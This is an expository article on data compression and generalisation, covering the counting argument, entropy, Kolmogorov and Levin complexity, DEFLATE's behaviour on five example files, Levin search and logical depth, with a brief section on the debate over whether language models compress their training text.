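# Compression under computational limits and what it says about generalisation

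## What compression, patterns and generalisation are

Data compression means writing data in fewer bits than it originally takes up. Generalisation, in statistics and machine learning, is success on cases that a learner has not met before. The two are related because a regularity that lets someone predict what comes next also lets them write the data more briefly. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the settings in which mathematicians can turn this old analogy into theorems, and much of the survey concerns computing time. A file can have a very short description that nobody could find within the lifetime of the universe, and definitions of compression differ on whether such a description counts.

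Idealised compression describes data by the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on the time needed to find or run that program. Bounded compression puts a stated limit on computation for both the encoder and the decoder. Everyday compression means shrinking a file with a general-purpose tool such as gzip, or writing a summary. The word "pattern" also has an idealised and a bounded sense. A short-description pattern is a regularity that some short program captures, whether or not anyone can find the program. An efficiently detectable pattern is a regularity that an observer can detect within a stated limit on computation.

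### Lossless compression and the counting argument

A lossless compressor consists of an encoder, which turns one string of bits into another, and a decoder, which turns the second string back into exactly the first. Summaries and JPEG photographs are lossy because you can't rebuild the original from them exactly. Most of the theory concerns lossless compression.

A compressor that allows exact recovery cannot shorten every string. It must give each string a different encoding, because a decoder can return only one string for each encoding, and there are too few short strings for this. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings (four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string), so no compressor can shorten all eight. In general, there are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−10) = 2^(n−9) − 1 strings of n − 10 bits or fewer. Fewer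 than 1 in 512 strings of n bits can therefore be shortened by ten bits or more.

The argument does not depend on how sophisticated the compressor is or how long it runs, so it applies to idealised compression as much as to gzip. The fraction of files that can be compressed also falls quickly as the required saving grows. Among million-bit files, fewer than one in 2^999, a number with 301 digits, can be shortened by even a thousand bits. Most codes in the theory are prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder reading from left to right can always detect where each codeword ends. The limit for these codes is tighter. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) points out that at most 2^m strings can have codewords of m bits or fewer. This reduces the 1 in 512 to 1 in 1,024.

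A lossless compressor that shortens some strings must lengthen others. The increase can be limited to one bit, by using the first bit to mark whether the rest is compressed or is the original string. Choosing a compressor therefore amounts to guessing which strings are likely to occur.

### Code lengths and probabilities

Codeword lengths correspond to probabilities. In a binary prefix code, a codeword of l bits takes up a share 2^−l of a total of 1. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix code with a given list of lengths exists exactly when these shares add up to at most 1. A shorter codeword takes a larger share and leaves less for the others. Probabilities also sum to 1, so a codeword of l bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−l, and an outcome of probability p corresponds to a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits.

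Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. The formula gives lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have these lengths. The message 100111 can then only be decoded as cloud, sun, snow. A report takes 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits if all four codewords are the same length.

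That average is the Shannon entropy of the source, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no prefix code can average fewer bits than the entropy and that the best one comes within one bit of it. The excess comes from rounding code lengths up to whole numbers, and a coder that treats a long message as one unit rounds only once. Arithmetic coding does this with little overhead, so it makes sense to measure outcomes in fractions of a bit. For a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, each head takes 3.32 bits and each tail takes 0.152 bits, an average of 0.469 bits per toss.

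The code works even if the probabilities are wrong. Someone who mistakenly believes that the coin lands heads 20% of the time can use the code that matches this belief and still recover every toss, but it will take an average of 0.522 bits per toss, more than with the correct probability. Any method that assigns probabilities to the next symbol, given the symbols so far, is therefore also a compressor. Its total code length is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the symbols that occurred, where p is the probability it assigned to each, so better forecasts make the file shorter.

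Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, observe that this sum is exactly the cross-entropy loss, which engineers routinely minimise when they train a neural network to classify. One of their examples is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A forecaster with no knowledge gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, and the 60,000 labels then take about 199,000 bits. A forecaster that always put 90% on the correct digit would need about 9,100. However, the decoder needs the same forecaster, so a sender who built it from the data must somehow convey it to the decoder.

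### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is a property of a source and gives little information about any one message. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however intricate the messages are. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed using programs to measure the information in a single string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones has a program of a few dozen bits plus a fixed overhead, because the program only has to contain the number and an instruction to repeat. Every string has a program that contains it in full, so K(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a small overhead. The counting argument also applies to programs, so most strings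 have a K close to their length.

The definition leaves open which programming language the program is in, but changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on the string. Anyone who has a short Java program for x can put a Java-to-LISP translator in front of it and obtain a LISP program for x, so the LISP value of K exceeds the Java value by at most roughly the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. A constant of 10,000 bits is a small correction for a file of a million bits, but it is far larger than a string of fifty bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives this as one reason why K is of little direct use on small data sets.

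The two theories of information agree on average. If a computer can calculate a source's probabilities, the mean value of K over the source's outputs is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most about the length of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one could, and it were a million bits long. A larger program could use it in a loop that goes through strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first whose K is at least two million bits. Such a string exists, by the counting argument. The loop adds perhaps a thousand bits, so the larger program has about 1,001,000 bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer program for K, because we can always raise the threshold.

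We can still bound K(x) from above, because the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound. If we run all the shorter programs in parallel for longer and longer, the bound will eventually fall to K(x). But we won't know when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt and output x.

### Two-part and prequential codes

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes the idea usable by considering a restricted family of descriptions instead of all programs. The family is narrow enough that a computer can find the shortest description or come close. Grünwald acknowledges that any such family will fail to compress some regular strings.

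The simplest design is the two-part code, which describes a model and then the data encoded with that model. Its length is L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the model and D the data. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 100 ones. The sender first states the number of ones, which lies between 0 and 1,000 and so takes 10 bits. Sender and receiver then both use the model "each bit is a one with probability 0.1", under which the string takes 469 bits, for a total of 479. If the model instead listed the entire string, the data part would take no bits, but the model part would take 1,000, so the total would be longer.

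The difficulty is choosing a code for the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) repeats Grünwald's earlier complaint that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another, and that the two-part recipe does not specify which code to use. Part of the problem is precision, because a parameter such as 0.1 is a real number and someone has to decide how many digits to send.

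A prequential code avoids the question by never sending a model. It encodes each item with a model trained only on the items before it. The receiver has already decoded those items, so it can train the same model. For a string of bits, the training procedure can be Laplace's rule, which forecasts a one with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits of which k were ones. If the string begins 0001, the rule gives those four bits probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5. Their product is 1/20, so encoding them takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. This is slightly more than sending the four bits directly, because the early forecasts are based on almost no data. The whole string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones takes about 474 bits, whatever order the ones come in.

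*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for neural networks as a protocol between two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the images, the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training recipe, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both retrain on the images whose labels she has sent so far. Bob ends up with Alice's final network without her sending any weights.

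The regret is the gap between the prequential length and the length under the final model, chosen in hindsight. In the example it is 474 − 469, a little over 5 bits. Like L(H) in a two-part code, it measures the extra bits needed because the model isn't known at the start. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the standard approximation of the regret for simple families with k adjustable parameters and N observations, (k/2) × log₂ N, which is 5.0 bits for one parameter and 1,000 observations. A well-designed two-part code comes about as close to the hindsight length, which suggests that the 10 bits used above to encode the exact number of ones were more precise than is justified for 1,000 bits of data.

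### Generalisation and the generalisation gap

A prequential code predicts each item before the model has seen it, so the code length measures how well the model predicts new cases as it learns. Learning theory usually sets up the test differently. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an unknown rule assigns a label to every input. The learner sees randomly drawn labelled examples and must produce a rule that, with high probability, mislabels at most a small fraction of new inputs from the same distribution. Generalisation in this sense does not cover how well the rule works if the distribution changes.

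The generalisation gap is the difference between a rule's error on new cases and its error on the cases it was fitted to. A spam filter that misclassifies 2% of the messages used to build it and 5% of later ones has a gap of 3 percentage points. A lookup table that stores every message with its label, and guesses at random on anything else, makes no errors on the stored messages but gets about half of the later ones wrong, a gap of about 50 points. A filter that guesses at random on every message gets about half wrong in both sets, so its gap is zero on average, though the filter is useless. A small gap means only that error on the old cases is a reliable guide to error on new ones, not that either error is low.

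Grünwald's example of a large gap is curve fitting. For any n points with distinct horizontal positions, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through all of them. If the points carry random measurement error, the curve will follow the error as well as the trend, and it will typically miss new points from the same source by a wide margin. A lower-degree polynomial fits the old points less well but predicts the new ones better. It also takes fewer bits to describe because it has fewer coefficients. Theorems known as Occam bounds limit the gap in terms of a rule's description length and the number of examples.

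### Five files

Five files of one million bits each show where the definitions differ. Four resemble sequences Grünwald uses to introduce the subject.

- File A is the pair 01, written 500,000 times.
- File B consists of independent bits, each a one with probability 10%. Its source has an entropy of 0.469 bits per bit, or about 469,000 bits for the whole file.
- File C holds the first million binary digits of pi, which begin 11001001000011111101.
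- File D is the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short secret seed into a long output which, if the design is sound, no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The seed has 256 bits. Somebody chose it at random and has kept it secret.
- File E records a million flips of a fair coin.

A learner can treat any of these files as a prediction problem by fitting a rule to the first 500,000 bits and counting its errors on the rest. Files A and C are fixed strings, while B, D and E depend on chance. General claims about B, D and E concern typical draws, because a fair coin could produce file A, though only with probability 2^−1,000,000.

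## Everyday compression and the two meanings of "low complexity"

Zip files are the most familiar form of compression. Zip programs and gzip both use a method called DEFLATE. Phil Katz designed it, and *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) is its public specification. DEFLATE exploits only two kinds of regularity, so we can predict what it will do to the five example files.

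### How DEFLATE works

DEFLATE treats a file as a sequence of bytes, which are groups of eight bits with 256 possible values. It first replaces repeats. As it moves through the file, it checks whether the next few bytes have already occurred within the previous 32,768 bytes. If they have, it writes a back-reference, a pair of numbers specifying how far back the decoder should go and how many bytes, from 3 to 258, it should copy. A byte that doesn't begin a repeat stays in the output as a literal.

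A back-reference can also copy bytes that it is still producing. If the last two bytes were X and Y, an instruction to go back two bytes and copy five produces XYXYX. A short repeating unit therefore needs to be written out only once, and back-references can produce the remaining repeats.

The compressor finds repeats with a table that lists, for each sequence of three bytes, the places where it recently occurred. It compares the upcoming bytes with the text at those places and uses the longest match. If a list is very long, the compressor searches only part of it, which saves time but can miss the longest match. The decoder does no searching. In zlib, the most common implementation, compression takes about 268 KB of memory at the default settings and decompression takes no more than about 40 KB, according to zlib's *Technical Details*.

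DEFLATE then uses a Huffman code to give short codewords to frequent symbols. Huffman's algorithm merges the two rarest symbols into one and repeats this until one symbol is left. Each merge adds one bit to the codewords of the symbols inside it. For the weather reports in the previous section, Huffman's algorithm first merges rain and snow (an eighth each), then merges the result with cloud (a quarter each), then adds sun. Rain and snow go through three merges, cloud through two and sun through one, so their codewords are 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits long, as in that section. DEFLATE has one such code for literals and copy lengths and another for distances. It can change both codes from one block to the next, and it stores only the codeword lengths, because a fixed rule turns the lengths into codewords.

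DEFLATE can exploit uneven symbol frequencies and exact repeats of three bytes or more that lie within 32,768 bytes of each other. It misses other patterns, including some very simple ones. For example, if a file consists of 40,000 random bytes followed by an exact copy, half of it is redundant, but DEFLATE saves practically nothing because each repeat is 40,000 bytes away from its original.

### What DEFLATE does to the five files

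Each file has 125,000 bytes. In file A every byte is 01010101. The compressor writes that byte once as a literal and then needs 485 back-references, each copying up to 258 bytes from one byte back. A reference takes at least two bits, one for the length and one for the distance, so the references alone take about 121 bytes. With code tables and headers, the output is under 200 bytes. But the output grows in proportion to the file, whereas a program that prints file A only has to contain the number of repetitions. For the same reason, zlib shrinks 50 MB of zeros to about 49 KB, although a format designed for long runs could store them in five bytes.

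File B has few repeats worth using but very uneven byte frequencies. Each bit is 0 with probability 0.9, so 43% of the bytes (0.9^8) contain only zeros. A Huffman code for these bytes gives the all-zero byte a 1-bit code and each of the eight bytes containing a single 1 a code of 4 or 5 bits. The average is 3.81 bits per byte, or about 476,000 bits for the whole file, compared with an entropy of 469,000. An actual gzip file will be somewhat larger, because the standard algorithm uses a back-reference whenever it finds a match, even where literals would take fewer bits. For example, three all-zero bytes take only three bits as literals.

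In file E all 256 byte values are about equally frequent, so a Huffman code needs about eight bits for each. Some sequences do repeat by chance. There are 2^24 possible sequences of three bytes and about 2^15 places to look for a match, so the compressor finds one at roughly 1 position in 512. But specifying one of 2^15 distances takes 15 bits, and a symbol that occurs once in 512 needs a codeword of about 9 bits. The reference therefore takes about 24 bits, the same as the three bytes it replaces.

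The same calculation applies to files C and D, because the known digits of pi and the output of a good pseudorandom generator have the same byte frequencies and chance repeats as coin flips. DEFLATE can store a block uncompressed, which adds five bytes per block, so C, D and E each grow by a few dozen bytes at most.

It matters that file C holds binary digits, because decimal digits stored as text can be compressed. The Canterbury Corpus' *Descriptions of the corpora* lists standard test files for compressors, including a text file of the first million decimal digits of pi. That file shrinks to somewhat less than half its size, because text uses eight bits per character and a Huffman code needs only about 3.4 bits per digit when all ten digits are equally frequent. The saving comes entirely from the small alphabet, so a million random digits would shrink just as much.

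### Why a tool's output size is only an upper bound

A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original. Their combined length is therefore an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity K, but not a lower bound. Mahoney (2010) gives the example of a million decimal digits of pi in *Data Compression Explained*. A code that treats all digits as equally likely needs at least 415,241 bytes on average, but some programs that print pi are only 52 bytes long. When a tool fails to shrink a file, the file lacks the patterns that tool uses but may still have others.

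The *Generic Compression Benchmark* shows how much the choice of tool matters. Its test files contain the outputs of a million random programs, each with a limit on its running time. Gzip reduced this data to about 60% of its original size, and the best entry to about 40%. Even that is far longer than the shortest description, because the generator and its seed, which is 28 letters by default, are enough to reproduce the whole file of several megabytes.

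The opposite error is to credit a tool with finding a pattern when the tool already contained the data. Mahoney demonstrated this in 2003 with a parody compressor, the *Better Archiver with Recursive Functionality* (BARF). BARF reduces each of the 14 files of a well-known benchmark to a single byte. The program, about 1 MB, contains all 14 files, and the byte identifies which one to output. For any other file that it can't shorten normally, BARF deletes the first byte and records it in the file's name.

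Serious contests count the decompressor's size so that entrants can't hide the data in it. The *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which offers prizes for compressing a 1 GB extract from Wikipedia, gives the example of a 1 GB decompressor that prints the extract from an empty archive. Nelson (2009) describes a stricter test in *The Million Random Digit Challenge*. Would-be inventors must write a program that exactly prints a file of a million random digits and that, together with any data it needs, is smaller than the file. Attempts began in 2002, and nobody had succeeded by the end of 2009.

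The same trick works with Kolmogorov complexity, since someone could choose a programming language with a one-word command that prints a particular file. The constant by which K can differ between languages is then about as large as the file.

### Discarding detail and summarising

JPEG images and MP3 recordings are also "compressed", in a different sense. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, describes a phone photograph that takes up 25 MB with every pixel written out and 3 MB as a JPEG. JPEG discards fine variations in colour that the eye barely registers. MP3 discards sounds outside the range of human hearing and quiet sounds that louder ones mask. What to discard depends on the receiver. Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in the recording.

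The size of a lossy file means little unless we know how much error is acceptable. The study of this trade-off is called rate–distortion theory. If the decoder may get 10% of the bits wrong, the instruction "print a million zeros" is an adequate lossy version of file B and takes almost no space. With the same allowance, even file E, a million fair coin flips with no pattern, can be compressed to nearly half its size, about 531,000 bits on average. Adding a list of corrections makes a lossy version lossless, but the list uses the bits that the lossy compression saved. For file B, listing the positions of the ones takes about 469,000 bits, which is the file's entropy.

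A summary discards more than a JPEG does, and it needn't resemble the original. "A million flips of a fair coin" is a good summary of file E. Most readers would learn all they wanted to know from it, and someone could use it to produce another file that would serve equally well for most purposes. But nobody could recover a single flip from it. Counting wrong bits doesn't measure how good a summary is, because that depends on what the reader needs.

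The dispute over whether language models "compress" their training text confuses these senses. At a May 2025 hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American copyright case, a speaker described an expert's view that training is like lossy compression, and illustrated it with a ZIP file that loses some of its contents, although ZIP compression is lossless. The legal scholar Matthew Sag quotes this passage in *The Fallacy of Compression* and argues that the word "compression" is technically accurate but misleading. A JPEG encoder discards the same categories of detail from every picture, by criteria fixed in advance, whereas a language model may retain one book nearly word for word and very little of another. Repeated copies make memorisation more likely, but beyond such generalities nobody can predict which books a model will retain. Evidence that a model memorised one work therefore doesn't show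 that it memorised the rest to a similar degree.

Conklin defends the term "compression". Training reduces tens of terabytes of text to a model measured in gigabytes, so the model can't store everything word for word. It keeps whatever helps to predict the next word, much as a JPEG keeps the details people are most likely to notice. He argues that discarding the rest forces the model to treat similar things alike, and that this is why it can generalise. He goes too far in contrasting this with lossless compression, which he likens to a lookup table. A lossless code built on good predictions has to capture the same regularities, and it then uses extra bits to record whatever the predictions missed.

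The disagreement here is smaller than the titles suggest, because Sag accepts that models learn compact representations of patterns in their training text. He objects to inferring "recoverable" from "compressed", and he is right, since a summary is much shorter than its source but can't be used to reconstruct it in full. Counting bits, including those for the model, shows whether a model plus a list of corrections is a short lossless code for a text. How much of a given book someone can recover from the model alone has to be measured separately for each book.

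### Short descriptions and cheap computation

"Low complexity" is ambiguous in a similar way. In Kolmogorov's sense, a pattern has low complexity if a short program produces it. In the study of algorithms, the phrase usually means that computing the pattern takes little time or memory. A string can have either property without the other. A program that contains file E in full and prints it runs about as fast as any program can, but it is as long as the file.

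File D has a short description. Even if the generator's code takes 10,000 bits, the code and the 256-bit seed together are about 1% of the length of the file. The program is also fast. But if the generator is sound, no efficient compressor can shrink the file much, because doing so would distinguish it from coin flips. So we need to distinguish between the small amount of computation needed to produce file D from the seed and the large amount needed to detect from the file that there is a seed.

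Mahoney describes a similar case, a million zero bytes encrypted under the AES cipher with the key "foo". The result looks random to any program that lacks the key. But a program that tried AES with every three-letter key would find the right one almost at once, because there are only 17,576 of them. With a 256-bit seed there are about 10^77 possibilities. Both files have short descriptions, but searching for the seed would take far longer.

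### Patterns that people notice

People are also observers with limited time, and the patterns they notice by eye resemble those that simple compressors use. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* compares several compression methods on a set of pictures. One method, which looks for repeated regions, captured almost every regularity that a viewer readily notices and a few that are easy to miss. Pictures that looked more regular also generally compressed more. However, all of the pictures came from cellular automata, very short programs in which a simple rule updates each cell according to its neighbours. None of the standard methods compressed a picture much if it was neither repetitive nor nested (containing smaller copies of itself).

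Files C, D and E would look like the same static to most people. But someone who knows how pi begins in binary could recognise file C within seconds and would then have a very short description of it. How briefly an observer can describe the same file therefore depends on what that observer knows.

Dessalles (2008) builds this dependence into the definition. He defines the complexity of a string s for an observer i as the size of the best compression the observer has been able to produce within a time t. His example is 122333444455555, which anyone familiar with numbers can shorten to "n repeated n times". DEFLATE can't use that rule, and it finds only the runs of fours and fives because it needs a repeat of at least three bytes. A person would miss most of the repeated strings that DEFLATE finds in a long file.

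Dessalles points out that his measure can be computed, given a computable model of the observer, by running the model for time t and recording the shortest description it has produced. Unlike K, the measure does not count descriptions found after t. If the observer is gzip, the measure is the size of gzip's output. Nobody has a complete model of a human observer, so in practice the value for a human is an estimate. The value also depends as much on the observer as on the string. A high value may mean that the string has no pattern, that the observer lacked the relevant knowledge, or that t was too short.

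### Four questions about any pattern

To say what kind of pattern a file has, we need to answer four questions.

1. **Does a short description exist?** This is the only question that idealised compression asks. A single example settles it in the affirmative, but a negative answer is usually beyond proof for a particular file, because nobody can compute K.
2. **Does the description run quickly?** The *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* offers an extreme case. If the universe is computable from simple initial conditions, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate it, locate the Wikipedia extract inside and print it. That would be a short description, but nobody could run it.
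3. **Can an observer quickly detect that a pattern is present?** This can be easier than finding the pattern. A computer can establish within moments that a number of 600 digits is not prime, for example, without finding any of its factors.
4. **Can an observer quickly find the description?** A description that is quick to run may be slow to find. According to the *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the MPEG video format has features that decoders handle easily but that no existing encoder can exploit.

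If the answers to the second and fourth questions are both yes, the answer to the third is also yes, because the observer can find the description, run it and compare the result with the file. The answers for the five files are as follows.

| File | Short description exists? | Runs quickly? | Quickly detectable? | Quick to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 01 repeated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: 10% ones | Partly: about 469,000 bits | Yes | Yes, by counting ones | Yes |
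| C: digits of pi | Yes | Yes | Yes, by comparing it with pi | Only if the search includes pi |
| D: generator output | Yes | Yes | No, if the generator is sound | No, if the generator is sound |
| E: coin flips | Almost certainly not | – | – | – |

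## Limits on the time needed to decompress

Idealised compression measures the length of a description but not how long it takes to run. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Kolmogorov's first paper on the subject suggested that some objects have very short programs, but that all of these take unrealistically long to run. Two standard measures take running time into account. K^t counts only programs that finish within a time limit, and Kt adds a penalty for running time to the program's length.

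### Time-bounded complexity and Levin complexity

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps.

The Levin complexity Kt(x), named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is the smallest value, over all programs that output x, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. It sets no fixed limit on running time, but each doubling adds one bit to the total. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore has a lower total if it takes less than 1,024 times as long to run.

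Raising t can lower K^t(x) but never increase it, because more programs can then finish in time. For a large enough t, K^t(x) equals K(x). *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) points out that K^t(x), like K(x), never exceeds the length of x by more than a constant. This is because a program that stores x and prints it is also fast.

Unlike K, both measures are computable. To find K^t(x), we can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps and take the length of the shortest one that outputs x. Programs that never halt are not a problem, because we stop them after t steps. But a million-bit file would require about 2^1,000,000 runs, so this is possible only in principle.

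Changing the programming language or the machine affects Kt slightly more than it affects K. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the standard result that a well-chosen universal machine lengthens the program by a constant and multiplies the running time by at most a constant times log t. For a program that takes 10^12 steps, log₂ t is about 40, so the log t factor adds only 5 or 6 bits to Kt.

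### The charge for time on the five files

Suppose a 1,000-bit program computes file C, the digits of pi, by a simple method. The number of steps grows roughly as the square of the number of digits, so a million digits take about 10^12 steps, or about 2^40. The running time therefore adds 40 bits, and Kt(C) is at most about 1,040. Faster methods take roughly 10^10 steps, or 2^33, which saves 7 bits. They lower the total only if their code is less than 7 bits longer, which is unlikely.

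With the figures used earlier, the generator's code and seed for file D take 10,256 bits together. If the generator takes 100 steps per bit of output, it needs 10^8 steps, or about 2^27. Kt(D) is then at most about 10,283. The table gives similar estimates for all five files, using round figures for program lengths and step counts.

| File | Program (bits) | Steps | Charge for time (bits) | Upper bound on Kt (bits) |
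|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 01 repeated | 100 | 10^6 | 20 | 120 |
| B: 10% ones | 470,000 | 10^8 | 27 | 470,027 |
| C: digits of pi | 1,000 | 10^12 | 40 | 1,040 |
| D: generator output | 10,256 | 10^8 | 27 | 10,283 |
| E: coin flips | 1,000,100 | 10^6 | 20 | 1,000,120 |

Files C and D both remain highly compressible, because running time adds few bits to the total for any program that could ever finish. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps per second since the beginning of the universe would have completed fewer than 2^120 steps, so running time adds fewer than 120 bits for any program it could have finished.

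K^t depends on the time limit. With 10^12 steps, the programs for C and D both finish, so both count as descriptions of their files. Two million steps are enough to copy a stored file but not to finish either of these programs, and no known program that produces either file within that limit is much shorter than the file itself.

### A string with a short description but no fast one

Some strings can be output by short programs, but by none that finish within a time limit, even a very generous one. Let x_n be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than n bits outputs within 2^n steps.

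For every n, there is an n-bit string x_n that no program shorter than n bits outputs within 2^n steps. Such a string exists because there are only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, too few to output all 2^n strings of n bits. K^t(x_n), the length of the shortest program that outputs x_n within t steps, is therefore at least n when t = 2^n.

However, a program can produce x_n by following its definition. It runs every program shorter than n bits for 2^n steps, crosses off each n-bit string that appears as an output, and prints the first string left. The instructions are the same for every n, so the program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. K(x_n) is therefore at most of order log n. For n = 1,000,000, writing n takes 20 bits. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits, K(x_n) is at most about 1,020, whereas K^t(x_n) is at least a million.

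There is no contradiction, because the short program exceeds the time limit. It runs about 2^n other programs for up to 2^n steps each, which takes up to about 2^(2n) steps. The earlier proof that no program can compute K used a similar construction, but it reached a contradiction because its short program printed a string that no short program can print at all. Here, the string is one that no short program can print quickly, so we can conclude only that the program printing it is slow.

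The Levin complexity of x_n is also at least n, because any program that outputs x_n either has at least n bits or runs for more than 2^n steps. In the second case, the time term alone exceeds n bits.

*Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) shows that x_n is not an isolated case. For every computable deadline, at least a constant fraction of the strings of length n that have a description of order log n bits when n is known also have a time-bounded complexity close to n. The program in the proof prints the string at a chosen position among those left over, instead of always printing the first, so each position that can be stated in few enough bits gives another example. But the proof guarantees only a tiny fraction, 1 in 2^(c+1), where c is roughly the length in bits of the program's fixed part. For a fixed part of 1,000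 bits, that is about 1 in 2^1,001.

Nobody could run the program for x_n when n is a million. It is less clear how much computation such a string requires when the deadline is more realistic. No short program can produce it much faster than the deadline, because that program would be a short description that meets the deadline. Korten and Santhanam (2025), in *How to Construct Random Strings*, consider deadlines t that are a fixed power of n. They show that a program can produce a string that is nearly incompressible within the deadline by running somewhat longer, for example for the square or cube of t, if certain unproven assumptions about the difficulty of computation hold. An ordinary computer might then be able to produce strings whose short descriptions are just too slow for a given deadline.

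### Levin's search

Kt is also connected to the time needed for a search. Levin search, which Levin introduced in 1973, applies to any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, first explains the idea with two programs. If we don't know which will solve a problem sooner, we can run them in alternate steps, which takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone.

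Levin search extends this to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the computing time. Instead, a program of l bits gets a share of 2^−l, which halves with every extra bit. If the programs form a prefix code, the shares add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that runs programs one after another:

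1. Set a budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Run each program of up to log₂ T bits for at most T × 2^−l steps, where l is its length, and check any output.
3. If an output is a correct answer, stop. Otherwise double T and go back to step 2.

Suppose a program of l bits takes t steps to produce a correct answer and check it. It finishes in the first round where T × 2^−l is at least t, that is, where T is at least 2^l × t, or 2^(l + log₂ t). A 30-bit program that takes 2^20 steps and a 40-bit program that takes 2^10 steps therefore both finish in the round with T = 2^50.

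The search stops when it reaches the correct program with the smallest value of l + log₂ t. Apart from the time spent on checking, this value is the Kt of the answer. Because T doubles each round, the last round's budget is less than twice the 2^Kt steps required. The earlier rounds together take no longer than the last one, so the whole search takes fewer than about 4 × 2^Kt steps.

Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, states that a program can list all the strings whose Kt equals k in about 2^k steps (his figure is e^k because he uses natural logarithms). He also notes that searching through candidate answers in order of their Kt, given the problem, is as fast as any method for solving the problem, up to a constant factor.

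That constant is about 2^l, where l is the length in bits of the best method's program. It doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but a 1,000-bit program makes it about 2^1,000. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* acknowledges that this factor limits how widely the search can be applied.

### Background knowledge

We can use Levin search to look for a short program that prints a given file, because we can check each program's output against the file. But the search time grows exponentially with the file's Kt. File D has a Kt of 10,283 bits, which is small compared with its length of a million bits, yet a search that starts with no information would take about 2^10,283 steps, far too many to run.

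The same search for file C would take about 2^1,040 steps, which is also hopeless, although someone who already knows pi can easily recognise the file. Conditional complexity makes this difference precise. Kt(x|y) is the Levin complexity of x when the program receives a string y as an input that does not count towards its length, and K^t(x|y) is the conditional version of K^t. The string y can represent whatever the observer already knows.

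Suppose y is a library of programs for 1,024 well-known constants, including a fast method for pi. Choosing a constant takes 10 bits, and calculating a million digits takes about 2^33 steps, so Kt(C|y) is about 43 bits plus a small overhead. A search of 2^43 steps takes about two and a half hours at a billion steps per second. Comparing only the first hundred digits of each constant would reduce this to less than a second.

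Knowing the generator makes less difference for file D. If y is the generator's code, the search only has to find the 256-bit seed. Kt(D|y) is then about 256 + 27 = 283 bits, so the search takes about 2^283 steps. That is still more than 2^160 times as many steps as the computer would have completed if it had run since the beginning of the universe.

Another way to include background knowledge is to change each program's share of the time. In the version of Levin search that *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes, each program gets a share equal to the probability that the searcher assigns to it in advance. A searcher who gives a program a probability of one half will wait at most about twice as long as if they had run that program alone, however long its code is.

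### Logical depth

K^t and Kt measure the length of a description and partly account for time. Charles Bennett proposed measuring the time itself, which he called logical depth. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time needed to compute it from a description close to the shortest.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett looks for a quantity that increases when a system organises itself, as when life develops on a lifeless planet, and rejects several candidates. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for coin flips, which are among the least organised sequences. Free energy, a physical measure of a system's capacity for change, falls when one bacterium multiplies in a bottle of nutrient, although the bottle full of bacteria is more complex than the sterile nutrient. The amount of information shared by distant parts of an object also fails, because a single hammer blow to a piece of glass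 produces matching fracture surfaces that share a great deal of information. A fossil, by contrast, is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. Bennett's own measure is meant to capture the length of an object's most plausible history, counted in steps of computation.

In the simplest version of the definition, the depth of x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) explains that the definition allows longer programs because the running time of the shortest program alone is an unstable measure, since a program a few bits longer might run much faster.

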